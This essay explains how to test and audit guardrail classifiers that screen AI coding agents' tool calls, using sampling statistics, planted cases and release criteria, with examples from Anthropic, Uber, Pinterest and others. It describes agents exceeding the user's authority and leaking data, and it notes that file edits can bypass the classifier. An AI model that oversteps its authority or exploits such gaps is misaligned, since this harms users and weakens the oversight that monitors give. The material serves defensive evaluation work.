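The developer starts by freezing a test set that nobody will use to train or adjust the guardrail. At Uber, Pal and colleagues keep three such sets: clear cases that every version should get right, attacks and borderline cases, and a sample of live traffic. They put near-duplicates and variants of the same attack together, either all in the development data or all in the test data. Otherwise, a guardrail could pass the test because it was developed on nearly identical cases.

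The second step is to sample the live cases from both allowed and blocked calls, using a method that ignores complaints and gives every call a known chance of selection.

Qualified reviewers then label the cases. They need the organisation's policy, the agent's actions and the user's instructions, but they should not see the guardrail's decision, which could sway them. For blocked calls, running the action in a sandbox can show what it would have done. Uber saves labour by having a stronger model judge each case first, also without access to the guardrail's decision. People then decide the cases where the model and the guardrail disagree, and a sample of those where they agree, since both can make the same mistake.

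Next, the developer reports false allows and false blocks separately, by severity. Anthropic has graded sessions on a scale from 0, for a reversible change to a scratch file, to 10, for irreversible harm to a whole company. A second scale records how explicitly the user asked for the action, which separates harm the user requested from harm the agent chose. Reporting the two kinds of error separately also makes small samples easier to recognise. *StepGuard* (2026) reports that a new training method raised accuracy from 82% to 88% on unsafe agent runs and from 68% to 76% on safe ones. The test had 50 runs of each kind, so the gains amount to three unsafe runs and four safe ones.

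Finally, the developer compares the update with the previous guardrail on the same calls. This can be surprisingly cheap, because only the calls on which the two versions disagree affect the comparison. Suppose they disagree on 150 of the week's 100,000 calls, and experts review all 150:

| | Dangerous | Safe |
|---|---:|---:|
| New version blocks, old version allows | 8 | 52 |
| New version allows, old version blocks | 2 | 88 |

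The new version makes six fewer false allows and 36 fewer false blocks. The experts do not know how many errors the two versions share, but those errors cancel out in the comparison.

McNemar's test, which *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) uses to compare versions of a coding tool, checks whether such a split could be luck. If neither version of the guardrail were better at stopping dangerous calls, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur 11% of the time. The evidence that safety improved is therefore weak, but the fall in false blocks is very unlikely to be luck.

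Combining different kinds of gains and losses can hide what changed. In *AgentGuard* (2026), reviewers compared 300 runs of a coding agent with and without a guardrail, and counted 129 safety gains and 32 adverse effects. Only seven of the 32 made the agent less safe. But 29 of the safety gains also obstructed some of the user's legitimate work, and the guardrail obstructed work in 55 runs altogether.

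### Anthropic's evaluation of March 2026

Anthropic tested its two-stage Claude Code classifier on three sets of actions. The first stage is a fast filter that gives a yes or no and errs towards blocking. The second stage is slower and reasons about the actions the filter flagged.

| Test set | Source | Fast filter alone | Full pipeline |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 10,000 real tool calls | Employees' ordinary use | 8.5% blocked | 0.4% blocked |
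| 52 real overeager actions | Sessions where an employee denied the action or someone flagged it later | 6.6% missed | 17% missed |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Generated attempts, many of them disguised | 1.8% missed | 5.7% missed |

In an overeager action, the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. The second stage lets more of these actions through but makes far fewer false blocks. If one call in 1,000 is dangerous, the second stage prevents about 8,100 false blocks per 100,000 calls and adds about ten false allows, or roughly one for every 780 false blocks prevented. An organisation that considers one false allow as bad as 40 false blocks should accept that trade.

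Anthropic treats the 0.4% as a false block rate, but does not say whether anyone labelled the 10,000 calls. If nobody did, any dangerous call that the classifier rightly blocked would count as an error. If one call in 1,000 were dangerous, about eight of the 40 blocks would be correct, and the true false block rate would be nearer 0.3%.

The 17% is much less certain because it rests on 52 actions. Anthropic gives only the percentage, which corresponds to nine misses. The 95% interval for the true miss rate runs from 9.4% to 29.7%, the two rates at which nine misses would be 1.96 standard deviations from the expected number. The expected number is 4.9 at the lower rate and 15.4 at the higher, with standard deviations of 2.1 and 3.3. Narrowing the interval to five points either side would take about 220 dangerous actions.

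Adding more actions from the same source would not remove the bias in Anthropic's sample, because denials and flags leave out harms that nobody notices. Suppose people notice one dangerous action in ten, and the classifier misses 17% of those but half of the others. Its overall miss rate would be 47%, but testing it only on actions found through denials and flags would still give 17%.

Anthropic also used the 52 actions to tune the fast filter and to decide how much of the session to give the classifier. Choices made this way tend to suit the test cases, so the miss rate on new actions could be higher.

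Anthropic ran a stricter test later in 2026 with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared the successful ones, which Anthropic used to strengthen the classifier. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had no access to. It caught about half of the attacks that the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Anthropic also reports that the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, but that figure includes the shared attacks, so the result on the unshared attacks is better evidence.

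A guardrail's measured error rates can differ greatly between test sets. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope or the level of risk was not. Claude Code let through 81.0% of the actions that exceeded the user's authority (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%). This was partly because 36.8% of all the actions that changed something were edits to files inside the project, which Claude Code allows without consulting the classifier. Among the actions it did judge, the classifier missed 70.3% of those it should have blocked and stopped 31.9% of the acceptable ones.

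Ji and colleagues attribute the difference between their miss rate and Anthropic's 17% to the workload, since they made their tasks ambiguous on purpose. Neither figure is the miss rate for ordinary use. Their test also exposed a gap that testing the classifier alone would not reveal. An agent can sometimes get the same result as running a command by editing a file, and the edit may never reach the guardrail. A test set should therefore include actions that the guardrail never sees.

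### How many calls an audit has to cover

In the invented week, 20 of the 99,520 allowed calls are dangerous. A random audit of 1,000 allowed calls would find 0.2 dangerous calls on average, and 82% of such audits would find none.

The rule of three gives the most that a clean audit can establish. If the true rate of dangerous calls is r, the chance of finding none in n random calls is about e^(−rn), which drops to 5% when rn is 3. After n clean calls, the developer can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below

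3 ÷ n

For 1,000 calls this is 0.3%, which would allow for about 300 false allows in the week, or 15 times the real number.

Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, show how the problem grows as the target gets rarer. To estimate recall from a random sample with a standard error of w, a developer needs about

recall × (1 − recall) ÷ (w² × base rate)

labels. With a recall of 80%, a base rate of one in 1,000 and a standard error of five percentage points, this comes to 64,000 calls. They would contain only about 64 dangerous ones, and the reviewers would spend nearly all their time on the rest.

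### Reviewing risky calls more often

A second model can direct reviewers to the calls most likely to be dangerous. Suppose it gives every allowed call a risk score, and the 1,000 highest-scoring calls contain 12 of the 20 false allows. Reviewers read 500 calls chosen at random from those 1,000 and 500 from the other 98,520.

The reviewers would find about six false allows, 30 times as many as in a random audit of the same size. To estimate the total, each false allow found in the high-risk group counts as two, because reviewers read half of that group, and each one found in the low-risk group counts as 197. This estimate is correct on average, but in 96% of such audits the reviewers would find no false allows in the low-risk group, and the estimate would be about 12. The developer should therefore report the groups separately. By the rule of three, if reviewers find no false allows in 500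 calls from the low-risk group, that group could still contain about 590.

Pinterest samples content this way every day. Its samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples that ignored the risk score, depending on the policy. Dobi and colleagues also ran simulations to test how heavily to rely on the score. Moderate use narrowed the uncertainty by 46%, but using the fourth power of the score made the uncertainty 2.9 times as wide as under moderate use. When they made the score much less accurate, the estimates became less precise but stayed correct on average. Staying correct on average depends on a minimum weight that gives even low-scoring items some chance of selection.

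In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) divide the cases into groups, then favour risky cases when sampling within each group. In a test on images of handwritten digits, 100 labels chosen this way were about as informative as 900 random ones. On a breast cancer dataset, sampling by a poor risk score alone did slightly worse than random sampling, but adding grouping made it better than random. On another set of digits, however, grouping reduced the benefit. The rarest errors in these tests affected 0.44% of cases, over 20 times the share of false allows in the invented week, so a guardrail audit could be harder.

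Reviewers' mistakes matter more as harms get rarer. If a reviewer wrongly marked one safe call in 1,000 as dangerous, they would flag about 100 safe calls among the week's allowed calls, and at most 20 dangerous ones. A second expert can check every flagged call, because there are few of them. When its estimate jumps, Pinterest similarly sends the items that most influenced the result to specialists before it accepts the change as real.

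### Planted cases

The developer can create dangerous calls instead of searching for them. The study of Claude Code testers used planted commands to measure people's attention, and the same method works on a guardrail. The developer submits a dangerous call to the guardrail, with the tool disconnected so that nothing can run. If the guardrail blocks all 100 planted leaks of applicants' files, the rule of three puts its miss rate for leaks of that kind below 3%, which no number of user complaints could establish.

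Blatant attacks make poor test cases because most guardrails catch them. Pal and colleagues tested a model that had only a general description of the agent it was guarding. It caught 92.6% of the overt attacks but only 57.3% of the requests that were merely outside the agent's job. The test used messages rather than tool calls, but subtle violations are probably harder to catch in tool calls too. The researchers easily created realistic violations by sending one agent, such as a banking assistant, requests that would be proper for another, such as a travel assistant. A developer could do the same with tool calls, for instance by giving the recruiter's agent a salary query that would be routine for the payroll team's agent.

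Planted cases measure how often the guardrail misses a kind of action, but not how often agents attempt it, so they cannot replace an audit of real calls. They can, however, help the developer estimate what share of dangerous calls the reviewers miss in an audit. If the developer mixes 50 planted cases into the reviewers' queue and the reviewers recognise 40, they are probably missing about a fifth of the real dangerous calls they review, or more if real ones are harder to recognise.

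### Estimating the harms nobody found

Capture-recapture can estimate how many harms users and auditors have both missed. Biologists use this method to estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

Suppose users report 12 confirmed harms over several months, a separate audit finds 30, and four appear on both lists. The audit found a third of the harms that users reported. If it also found a third of all the others, the total is

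12 × 30 ÷ 4 = 90

The two lists contain 38 different harms, so about 52 remain unknown. Users reported four of the 30 harms the audit found, so the estimated reporting probability is 13%.

The estimate is rough because the overlap is only four harms. An overlap of two would have given a total of 180, and an overlap of six would have given 60.

A more serious problem is that users and auditors may both find obvious harms more easily than hidden ones. Suppose there are 42 obvious harms and 160 hidden ones. Users report 12 obvious harms and no hidden ones. The audit finds a third of the obvious harms (14) and a tenth of the hidden ones (16). The lists again have 12 and 30 entries with about four in common, so the estimate is again 90, but the true total is 202.

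The estimate would be about right if the audit had the same chance of finding every harm, even if users reported only the obvious ones. A random draw gives reviewers the same chance of reading about each harm, but they may still recognise some harms more easily than others. The developer can test for this with planted cases, or treat 90 as a probable minimum. The estimate can also be too high if users mostly report deleted files and auditors mostly find leaks, because the overlap will be too small.

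### When to accept, limit or roll back an update

The developer should write down the criteria for release before looking at the results. In Sangfor's system for updating its guardrail, Ming and colleagues release a new version if its F1 score is at least 95 on the new threat and has dropped by no more than five points on any earlier one. A version that scores below 90 on the new threat goes back for new training data, and one in between gets further training. After a second failure, the case goes to a person.

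A fixed rule prevents wishful readings of a disappointing result, but F1 merges the two kinds of error. On a test with 100 dangerous and 100 safe cases, a guardrail that misses nine dangerous cases and blocks no safe ones scores 95. So does one that catches every dangerous case and blocks ten safe ones. An organisation that counts a false allow as 40 false blocks should strongly prefer the second, so its criteria need separate limits:

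| Decision | False allows | False blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Accept for everyone | The update catches every severe test case that the old version caught, and stops more dangerous calls among the reviewed disagreements than chance would explain | Any increase costs less than the harm prevented, at the organisation's chosen weight |
| Limit to some teams or to reversible actions | The improvement could be chance, or the test has fewer than 100 cases of some severe kind of harm | The increase falls mainly on one team or one kind of work |
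| Roll back | Reviewers confirm a severe false allow that the old version would have blocked, or the audited rate passes a limit set in advance | The audited rate passes its own limit, or users start to switch the guardrail off |

At Uber, the software that proposes a change cannot alter the test labels or approve its own proposal. Someone independent of the change reviews every release. After its trial run, the new version makes real decisions for a limited share of traffic. It takes over only if both stages go well. The previous version stays available throughout.

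The audit continues after release, and the developer has to decide how large a change should raise an alarm. Pinterest alerts an employee when a weekly figure moves by more than the smallest change it can reliably detect from its sample. This threshold is 5% to 6.5% of the usual level for three typical policies, with 10,000 to 100,000 items labelled a day, mostly by a language model. A guardrail team with 1,000 expert labels a week could detect only much larger changes, so it should also rerun the planted cases regularly.

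Rolling back can also let dangerous calls through. In the earlier comparison, the new version blocked eight dangerous calls that the old one allowed, but allowed two that the old one blocked. Rolling back would stop those two but let the other eight through. If the two calls that the new version missed are the same recognisable kind of action, the developer can block it with a written rule and keep the rest of the update. If they have nothing obvious in common, or the harm is too severe to risk a repeat, the developer should restore the old version while experts look for the cause.
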